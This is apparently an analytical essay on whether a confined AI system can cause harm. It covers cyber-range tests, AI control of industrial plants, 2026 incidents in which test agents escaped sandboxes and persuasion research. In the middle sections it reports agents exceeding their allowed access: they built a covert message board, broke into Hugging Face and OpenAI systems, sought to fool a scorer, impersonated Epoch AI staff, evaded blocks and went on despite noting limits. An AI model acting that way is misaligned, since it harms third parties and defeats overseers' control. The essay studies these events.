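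Ten attempts is a small sample, so with three successes, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a failure may alert the people defending the network. The AI Security Institute's test ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, so the model did not have to break in first. In a test published in July, the institute noted that its ranges still lacked these defences.

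A defended plant would be harder to attack in other ways too. The builders of a range make sure there is a route to the target, but a well-run plant may not have one. If it does, the attacker still has to understand the pumps and valves well enough to cause harm, and to defeat any mechanical protection. The results show that an AI system can attack a small, poorly defended network from inside without a person guiding each step, but not that it could overflow the tank in a plant with a working float switch.

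But models' cyber abilities are improving quickly. The AI Security Institute also measures models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend predicted. The exact rate is uncertain because the estimate depends on few long tasks, and experts guessed the completion times for many of them. Companies have also released stronger models since those tests.

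Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Security experts have questioned this because the internet is fragmented, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). The article reasonably argues that an attacker would not need the whole internet, since many banks, airlines and other businesses rely on a few providers. The Microsoft outage supports this, although a bug caused it rather than an attack.

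### AI at the controls

An AI system doesn't have to hack into a plant if the owner has given it control. Google has let a learned model control the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Every five minutes, the model receives readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and sends the settings it selects to the cooling equipment. Google reported energy savings of around 30%, so other operators might want to do the same.

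To protect the equipment, the control system in Google's data centre checks each setting from the model against limits that the operators have chosen, and blocks any setting outside them. The operators can also take back control at any time. Like the float switch, this check works whether the model has made a mistake or is pursuing a bad plan, although the check is software and could have faults of its own.

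Chemical plants have also begun using AI to control equipment. In 2022, the Japanese equipment maker Yokogawa reported that a learning system had run a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, for 35 days. Like Google's system, it was trained for one process and could not browse the web or write code. Elsewhere, operators commonly use AI only to predict when a machine will need repair or to flag unusual readings, and leave a person to decide what to do.

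In December 2025, American and Australian cyber-security agencies and their partners in several other countries published principles for using AI in industrial control. They advised operators to consider whether they needed AI at all, keep people responsible for decisions, and make sure that a plant could fall back to a safe state if the AI failed. They also advised against letting language models make safety decisions. In January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published more general principles for connecting industrial equipment to networks, including having a plan to isolate it in an emergency.

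This advice is sound, but it is not binding and may become hard to follow. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, warned that society could come to depend on AI agents to operate essential infrastructure because they are cheaper and more efficient. Stopping a faulty agent might then be difficult if doing so would cause other systems to fail. They also pointed out that agents built on the same model could share the same weaknesses. A thousand water companies using one model might therefore all make the same mistake on the same day, which would be unlikely if they used different software.

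### When recovery is not quick

A defender of the popular claim can fairly reply that these disasters were mostly short. Ukraine's customers had power again within hours, and American flights resumed the same evening. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. These events harmed society, but it recovered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes the worst outcomes seriously, but argues that showing AI could cause severe disruption is a much weaker claim than showing it could cause extinction or a permanent collapse.

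The reply is strongest when a fault stays in one place and people have another way to do the work. Backups often don't ensure this, and a second copy of a system gives little protection if the same fault can disable both copies. At the FAA, the faults affected both primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). Microsoft had divided its network into partitions to contain failures, but a separate problem let this one spread.

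Restarting can also be difficult. IBTimes UK reported that when Microsoft's engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers again. The engineers had to repair them in groups and restore the traffic gradually. Restoring a country's electricity after a blackout is similarly difficult, because operators must balance supply and demand as they reconnect each area, and many power stations need outside electricity to start.

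Physical damage takes longest to repair. The Ukrainian engineers could close the breakers because the intruders had opened them without destroying them. If an attack destroyed large transformers, which raise or lower the voltage between parts of the grid, the owners might wait two years or more for new ones. Utilities keep some spares, so they could cope with losing a few, but they would have much more trouble if many failed at once.

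An ordinary fault also does nothing to stop people from repairing it. Microsoft's bug did not move to another program when the engineers found it. In Ukraine, the intruders deliberately hindered the recovery because they wanted the outage to last. They erased files from computers the companies needed and flooded a call centre with calls, so customers could not report outages. An AI agent could do the same without wanting anything in the way they did, if its task required the power to stay off and it could find another way to keep it off.

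## What happened in 2026 when AI systems left their test environments?

The AI Security Institute's ranges were simulated networks, so models there could not hurt real companies. In several other tests in 2026, AI agents reached real companies' systems. These incidents bear directly on the reach premise because the hardware did not move and, in most cases, the testers had also meant to close the connections.

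The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Both companies have published accounts of it. Three outsiders also investigated: two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### A test with impossible tasks

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some tasks had no solution, because the weakness could not reveal the flag.

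OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with the other agents. The agents could reach one service, an internal store for installing software, which could fetch that software from the internet. OpenAI had also switched off several safeguards that it applies to its public models, including filters against hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

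About 95% of the agents later involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next evening, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave short messages in the software store and used it to ask for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and developed rules for managing shared equipment. Some also got onto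 the internet by exploiting flaws in the store that its makers did not know about.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents could have passed the test without attacking anyone. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and their messages show that they expected an automatic scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues in records of earlier tests on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

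OpenAI says the agents mainly wanted to look up solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer was the stronger motive. Wijk's team had an AI system classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Most agents gave both reasons, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

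On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts that someone had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network.

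About 700 agents took part. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in. The participants were still a small minority of all the agents OpenAI had launched, most of which never found the board. Early on 12 July, many agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

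### The damage

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Schneier writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the agents read the contents of only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

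OpenAI later established that its agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The agents altered one private collection, but the change never reached a product. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials, and it advised its users to replace theirs. It also brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to the police.

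The agents had also taken over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. Modal said the agents had not broken into its own platform. They stored stolen material in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI was also a victim. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a group of computers in its research network. The company had to rebuild those systems, but the breach did not affect its products or its customers' data. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model, and it delayed other large training runs.

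This was a small disaster compared with the November outages. Two technology companies lost data, money and a great deal of staff time, but there is no sign that it interrupted anyone's medical care or travel. The agents had enough access to do worse. Other organisations download models from Hugging Face and run them on their own computers, so an intruder who altered those models might have spread the damage much further. The agents' isolation had already failed, and the damage stayed limited because they had little reason to alter the models, as doing so would not have helped them pass the test.

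### Nine weeks of warnings

OpenAI's agents had been testing the limits of their sandboxes since at least 8 May. That day, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open. It tried to get out through the software store and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and others began to do the same. By 26 May, some agents had internet access. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time.

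On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, closed one of the routes the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response had not realised that the message board existed. Agents built a new one on 8 July.

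Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. The company has admitted that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in within about two days but did not know who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July, eight days after OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, their activity inside OpenAI set off the company's own alarm. The companies connected the two incidents on 20 July, when they found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. Throughout this time, OpenAI was able to shut the agents down but did not know that it needed to.

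OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. That is plausible, but the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the system may not have worked as well in July.

### How far to trust the independent review

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and 1.2 million entries from the message board. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident or how training had produced the agents' behaviour.

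The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the records, the agents had experimented with making one command look like another.

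We should therefore treat the detailed counts as approximate. The general account is more reliable because Hugging Face reached much of it separately. Before it knew whose agents were involved, it had examined more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack.

### Internet access left open by mistake

Testers had accidentally left other agents connected to the internet, so those agents did not need to break out. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, was involved in incidents with models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* explains that Irregular had designed its tests around fictional companies, some of which shared names with real ones. An agent with internet access could therefore attack the real company by mistake.

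In May, Google's model Gemini entered protected systems at three organisations in this way. It guessed passwords in one case and found exposed credentials in the other two, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. Google's vice-president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that the model thought the sites were part of the test, and that it stopped in all three cases. She gave no reason for this in her published comments, but TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that the agents stopped once they determined that the systems were outside the test. Google learned of the incident only in late July, when Irregular told the companies whose models were affected.

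Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. It blamed a "misunderstanding" that had given the models internet access. Meta said in August that its incident involved neither an escape from a sandbox nor a sophisticated attack. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems.

### Epoch AI's website

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents would respond to an impossible task unrelated to hacking. It asked agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist. FrontierMath is a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The company repeatedly instructed the agents never to stop or give up.

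On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and confidential test records. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages, posing in some as Epoch AI employees. They also sent 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch AI had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it read the agents' records, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

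The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents recognised it as a copy and reached the real one. When the testers blocked the addresses the agents were using, an agent switched to a new one. After the testers blocked all direct connections, an agent read the site's public pages through an outside service. The agents also shared methods of attack through a message board they had made in a software repository, much as OpenAI's agents had in July.

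The reports describe many attempts to get confidential material from the live site, but the only successful credential theft they mention was from a deliberately vulnerable copy. In a later experiment, which Epoch AI had agreed to, agents with internet access sent more than 65,000 further requests to its live site.

Trajectory Labs also put agents in environments with no network. In all three completed runs, the agents disabled a fake control that appeared to block their connection. This gave them no network access, so the isolation held. TecnoAndroid wrongly presents the result as proof that even complete isolation did not stop the agents.

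Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs says it never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, but admits it should have had Epoch AI's permission. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the company suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. Epoch AI has not independently confirmed which model the agents were using.

| Test | What the testers meant to close off | How agents got through | What they reached | When people noticed |
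|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The internet and other agents | They exploited flaws in a software store | Hugging Face, accounts at two other companies and OpenAI's research network | Hugging Face in about two days; OpenAI eight days after the break-in began |
| Google and Irregular, May | Real companies' systems | Testers left internet access open | Protected systems at three organisations | Google learned in late July |
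| Anthropic, disclosed in July | The internet | Testers gave access through a misunderstanding | Three organisations | By July |
| Meta and Irregular | Real companies' systems | Same problem, according to Irregular | No sandbox escape, according to Meta | By August |
| Trajectory Labs, October | Epoch AI's live site, after the first day | No barrier reported at first; agents later got round several | The live site, with no reported theft of confidential data | Epoch AI the same day; Trajectory Labs by the next morning |

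Neither the companies nor the news reports mention any physical injuries. The agents were trying to get test answers and passwords, and the systems they reached stored data and did not control machinery.

### Were these just security failures?

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lessons of the Hugging Face attack are old ones, such as isolating anything that runs code and monitoring credentials, but that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

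There is good evidence for this view. OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same login for the software store, removed safeguards and continued after several warnings. It had trained a model to persist, then gave it impossible tasks that called for hacking. After the incident, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran them with the instructions and software that surround its public models. In the Irregular tests, the agents were practising hacking as instructed, but the testers had sent them to the wrong target.

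OpenAI's agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness. In the working notes that a model generates before it acts, many of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." These notes may not fully explain what caused an agent's behaviour, but they show that the limit was part of the information it was using.

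A few agents refused. In another case, an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. One objected that this would be manipulating a person outside the sandbox, and the first agent dropped the idea. But such objections rarely made much difference. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was finding out what it could do, and was fairly cautious about it. He is probably right, and that is a reason to reject the idea that the machine was malicious. It is less reassuring about confinement, since the agents broke into the company anyway.

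The October tests also show that hacking tasks and missing safeguards cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because Trajectory Labs gave the agents mathematics problems and left Google's built-in protections on. But it designed the test to provoke bad behaviour and kept telling the agents not to give up, so the results show what such agents can do under pressure, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

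OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, also called it a warning shot on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and said that in her personal view it might be the last one we get. OpenAI may prefer to emphasize the power of the technology over the alerts that were ignored, but it published evidence of both.

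The two explanations are compatible. Security mistakes explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them carried on even though so many of them had written that the attack was out of bounds. A defender of confinement can say that better precautions would probably have prevented most of these incidents, which supports the weaker claim that people can contain a machine if they take enough care. But all these machines were in buildings, so this argument does not support the view that a machine in a building is harmless.

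Somebody may still be responsible even if no human directed the attack. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because the worm's author, a student, released it on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent would matter less if the question were whether OpenAI had been negligent.

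### Were the agents really agents?

On the behavioural theories, OpenAI's agents are much clearer cases of agency than a thermostat or a chatbot answering one question. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. When the agents expected the scorer to reject their flags, they looked for another way to pass. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's network might be connected to the programs in the test, and it largely lost interest in the attack after other agents found no connection. This pattern is what Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent predicts, although these were not controlled experiments. Dennett would probably agree, because a week of coordinated work is hard to explain without assuming that the agents were trying to pass a test.

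Jaeger could reply that the goal of passing came from OpenAI. It did, but the agents also took on tasks that other agents had invented. On the theory of Barandiaran and colleagues, it is unclear whether the agent would be one run of the model, the model itself or the whole group on the message board. None of these produces or maintains itself as a bacterium does, so on that theory the July attack involved no full agents, even though it forced Hugging Face to rebuild its servers. Supporters of intention-based theories would disagree about whether the agents' notes express real intentions.

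The incident also provides some evidence about survival instincts. To learn how the scorer worked, agents on the message board asked for volunteers to run experiments that might end their own runs or make them fail their tasks. Several agreed. One hesitated because it had plenty of computing budget left, but then wrote that its chance of success was probably close to zero, so the sacrifice was rational. An animal with a strong drive to survive would be unlikely to reason this way, which fits LeCun and Zador's view that machines need not share that drive. It also fits Russell's argument that staying switched on is valuable to a machine only while it helps to achieve a goal. These agents gave up their own runs fairly readily, yet in the same week they broke into another company to pass a test.

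## Can a system that only produces text do harm through its readers?

OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face because they had tools and found a network connection. A machine with neither, kept in a locked room, could only answer typed questions with text on a screen. It could not send a command to a pump or a bank, but its text could still have effects outside the room if readers followed its advice, were persuaded of something by it, or did physical work on its instructions.

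### Advice that people follow

In 2025, the doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk published a case report about a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online. Three months later he was paranoid and hallucinating from bromide poisoning, and he spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not check what he had read. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

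One case does not tell us how common such harm is. That depends on how many answers people act on, what share of them are harmful, and how many of the harmful ones somebody catches first:

harmful actions = answers acted on × share that are harmful × share of those that reviewers miss.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose people would act on 100,000 of a machine's answers each day, and 0.1% of these answers, or 100, are harmful. If reviewers catch 95% of the harmful answers before anyone acts, people still act on five a day, or 1,825 a year.

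Confinement by itself changes none of the three numbers. The number of answers people act on depends on how many readers there are and how far they trust the machine. The share of those answers that are harmful depends on the model and the questions, and the share of harmful answers that get past review depends on the reviewers. Moving the machine to a deeper basement or cutting its network connection makes no difference if somebody carries the same answers to the same readers. Carrying answers by hand is slow, so fewer people would get them. That would reduce the harm, but the people who no longer got answers would also miss the useful ones.

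Better reviewing would help more. If reviewers caught 99% of the harmful answers, only one a day would get through. But reviewers would find it hard to stay that accurate when 999 in every 1,000 answers are harmless, because people who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking carefully. The average also doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are, since five harmful actions could mean five wasted afternoons or five patients taking the same wrong dose.

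We also need to know what people would have done without the machine. If they would have asked human advisers whose mistakes led to eight harmful actions a day, the machine reduces the total by three. It still harms the five people who followed its bad advice, but banning it would make things worse overall. The calculation therefore shows only that we can't infer the result from where the machine is, not that we shouldn't use it.

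### Persuasion

The man who gave up salt was looking for advice, but a persuasive text can also affect people who had no question or who began by disagreeing. In role-plays that began in 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk human gatekeepers into releasing it. He succeeded with three of five, according to his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*. He never published the conversations, ran no controls, and called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

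Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Software assigned the partners at random, and participants weren't told whether theirs was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

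Compared with the control group, people who talked to an AI model moved about 13 points towards the proposal. The human persuaders also changed people's minds, but by less:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online survey panel | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
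| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The figures in the last row add up to more than 13 because they compare the coached debaters with the AI models in their own experiment, which did slightly better than the average. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even the best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points.

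The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. An AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while 18 canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity raised it by 7 pence. Nobody was harmed. The experiments measured how well the models could persuade when the researchers told them to, and whether that ability does harm depends on what people use it for.

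The AI models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. This pattern doesn't prove that the claims caused the change. But limiting the models' speed and length was a form of confinement that worked without changing their hardware.

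The effects were also mostly short-lived. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

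A change of 2 points would matter little to most people, but it could decide a close vote, and a persuader who returns the day before the vote does not need the effect to last. Getting anyone to listen is a bigger problem for a would-be manipulator. The researchers paid participants for a quarter of an hour of their attention, which few political campaigns can do. Political advertising usually gets much less attention, and Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found only small effects in 59 randomised experiments on it, regardless of who sent or received the message.

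Other studies suggest that the results depend on the kind of conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found sizable effects on political behaviour, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not necessarily the ones that got people to act. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) examined how arguing with an AI partner affected participants' attitudes towards their political opponents. The effects depended mainly on which side participants had to argue, and the paper concluded that the presence of AI alone was not enough.

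### Chatbots and people in crisis

An average effect of a few points can hide a much larger effect on a few vulnerable people. Families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over deaths and mental breakdowns that they say the chatbots helped cause. We have to separate their allegations from what has been established.

The best-known lawsuit concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the chatbot had emotionally manipulated him and made him dependent on it. In January 2026, Character.AI and its business partner Google agreed to settle her case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The companies settled Garcia's case and one over a 13-year-old girl's death without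 admitting liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, so the settlements leave undecided whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

The psychiatrist Joe Pierre counted at least ten known lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI's parent company by the end of 2025, involving seven people who had died by suicide (Frances, 2026, *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*). By March 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than a dozen suits over deaths and other harm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*). The plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These complaints describe what the families believe and hope to prove.

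According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, courts have rejected, in preliminary rulings, the argument that Section 230, an American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also protects chatbot companies. These rulings allow cases to continue but do not decide whether a chatbot caused a death. In March 2026, in a case about social media rather than chatbots, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman's mental health through the design of their platforms and awarded her $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal.

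It is hard to tell from the number of deaths whether chatbots caused them, because so many people in distress use chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people each week. Some of them would have died even if chatbots had never existed, and some may be alive because a chatbot told them to call someone. Researchers would have to compare similar people with and without access to chatbots to learn the overall effect.

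Peer-reviewed research has established the narrower point that chatbots can respond inconsistently. McBain and colleagues (2025), in the journal *Psychiatric Services*, put 30 questions about suicide to three leading chatbots 100 times each, and asked clinicians how risky it would be to answer each question. Two of the chatbots never directly answered the questions the clinicians considered most dangerous, but none of the three reliably distinguished between intermediate levels of risk. The researchers tested replies to single questions, so they did not measure what happens to a real person over months of conversation. Companies have since replaced those models.

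The evidence is strong enough that a defender of confinement should not dismiss the possibility that chatbots have caused deaths, but it does not show how many they have caused, if any.

### People who do the physical work

A system that only produces text can also get people to act for it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or just by asking. It mentions a language model whose output drew hundreds of people to a nonexistent Halloween parade, although nobody had given the model that goal.

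A better-documented case of an AI agent directing paid workers is a shop in San Francisco. In 2026, the start-up Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the name, interior design and stock of books, candles and games. Within five minutes of starting, it had set up profiles on recruitment sites and written a job description, according to the company's account in The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*. It interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. Some applicants did not realise they were talking to an AI. Luna also found contractors to paint the shop.

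The operators also chose the project, signed the three-year lease, and helped with permits, which Luna had trouble with. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the workers are formally employed by Andon Labs, which pays them and steps in when necessary. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, but got one of its new employees to come in at the last minute.

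According to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna recommended dismissing a worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. News reports in August said that Luna had fired the worker. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it gave only warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable.

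Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson describes such businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). This is an exaggeration at least for the dismissal, because people raised the matter and made the final decision. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw little purpose in the shop except to advertise Andon Labs, and the company does have an interest in making Luna look independent. But the two employees came to work because of messages that software wrote, and they stocked the shelves.

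Other agents may find workers more easily. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Registering does not commit anyone to work, so the figure does not measure how many people have done any. The paper warns that criminals who need someone on the spot have had to recruit accomplices slowly and at some risk, whereas software can now order the work online. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) similarly argues that an agent that hires people can do whatever they can do, such as drive cars and move objects.

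Luna had a credit card and internet access, and agents on RentAHuman also need a connection. The machine in the locked room has neither, so a person would have to place its advertisements and pay the wages. That person is a safeguard if she reads what she passes on and has the authority to stop it, but a weak one if her job is simply to pass it on. For example, a building firm could print an isolated machine's plan each morning and hand it to the workers, and the machine would be directing them without a network.

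### Are readers free to refuse?

A defender can object that in all these cases the machine only produced words. A reader can ignore words, unlike a bullet, so the harm comes from the reader's decision. The objection is partly right. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the people who initially opposed a proposal still did not support it after talking to an AI model. A free decision can also make the reader responsible for what she does, although the text may still be one of the causes.

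But a reader can only refuse bad advice if she can recognise it. A mathematician can run a machine's proof through a separate checking program, so she doesn't need to trust the machine. The participants in the persuasion experiments had no similar check. They could reject everything their partner said, but they could not pick out the false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

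A short warning beforehand makes people slightly less susceptible to AI persuasion, and takes almost no effort to provide. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) combined several experiments in which some participants read such a warning before talking to an AI model. The warnings reduced the model's effect by about 2 points.

Readers must also be able to refuse without serious consequences. A tourist can ignore a chatbot's choice of restaurant, but a warehouse worker who ignores the instructions on her screen may lose her job. The shop workers in San Francisco are better protected, because Andon Labs guarantees their pay and can overrule Luna. Someone in a severe mental crisis may be less able to refuse than these workers, even if nobody is pressuring him. A courier may be free to turn down a delivery but see no reason to, because he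 does not know what is in the parcel.

The person who could refuse to follow a machine's advice is often not the one who gets hurt. A patient does not choose whether her doctor follows the advice, just as the postmasters could not choose whether the courts believed Horizon. Individual refusals also matter less when there are many readers. If a million people read a harmful suggestion and only one in 100,000 acts on it, ten people will act on it, even though almost every reader could correctly say that she would not.

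An institution's freedom to refuse a machine's advice depends on its alternatives. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions to AI do not necessarily lose control, because they may keep the right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A hospital with enough experienced doctors can reject a machine's diagnosis and make its own. If it has let most of those doctors go, it still has the right to reject the diagnosis, but its patients will have to wait for a second opinion.

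## Can a confined machine be switched off in time?

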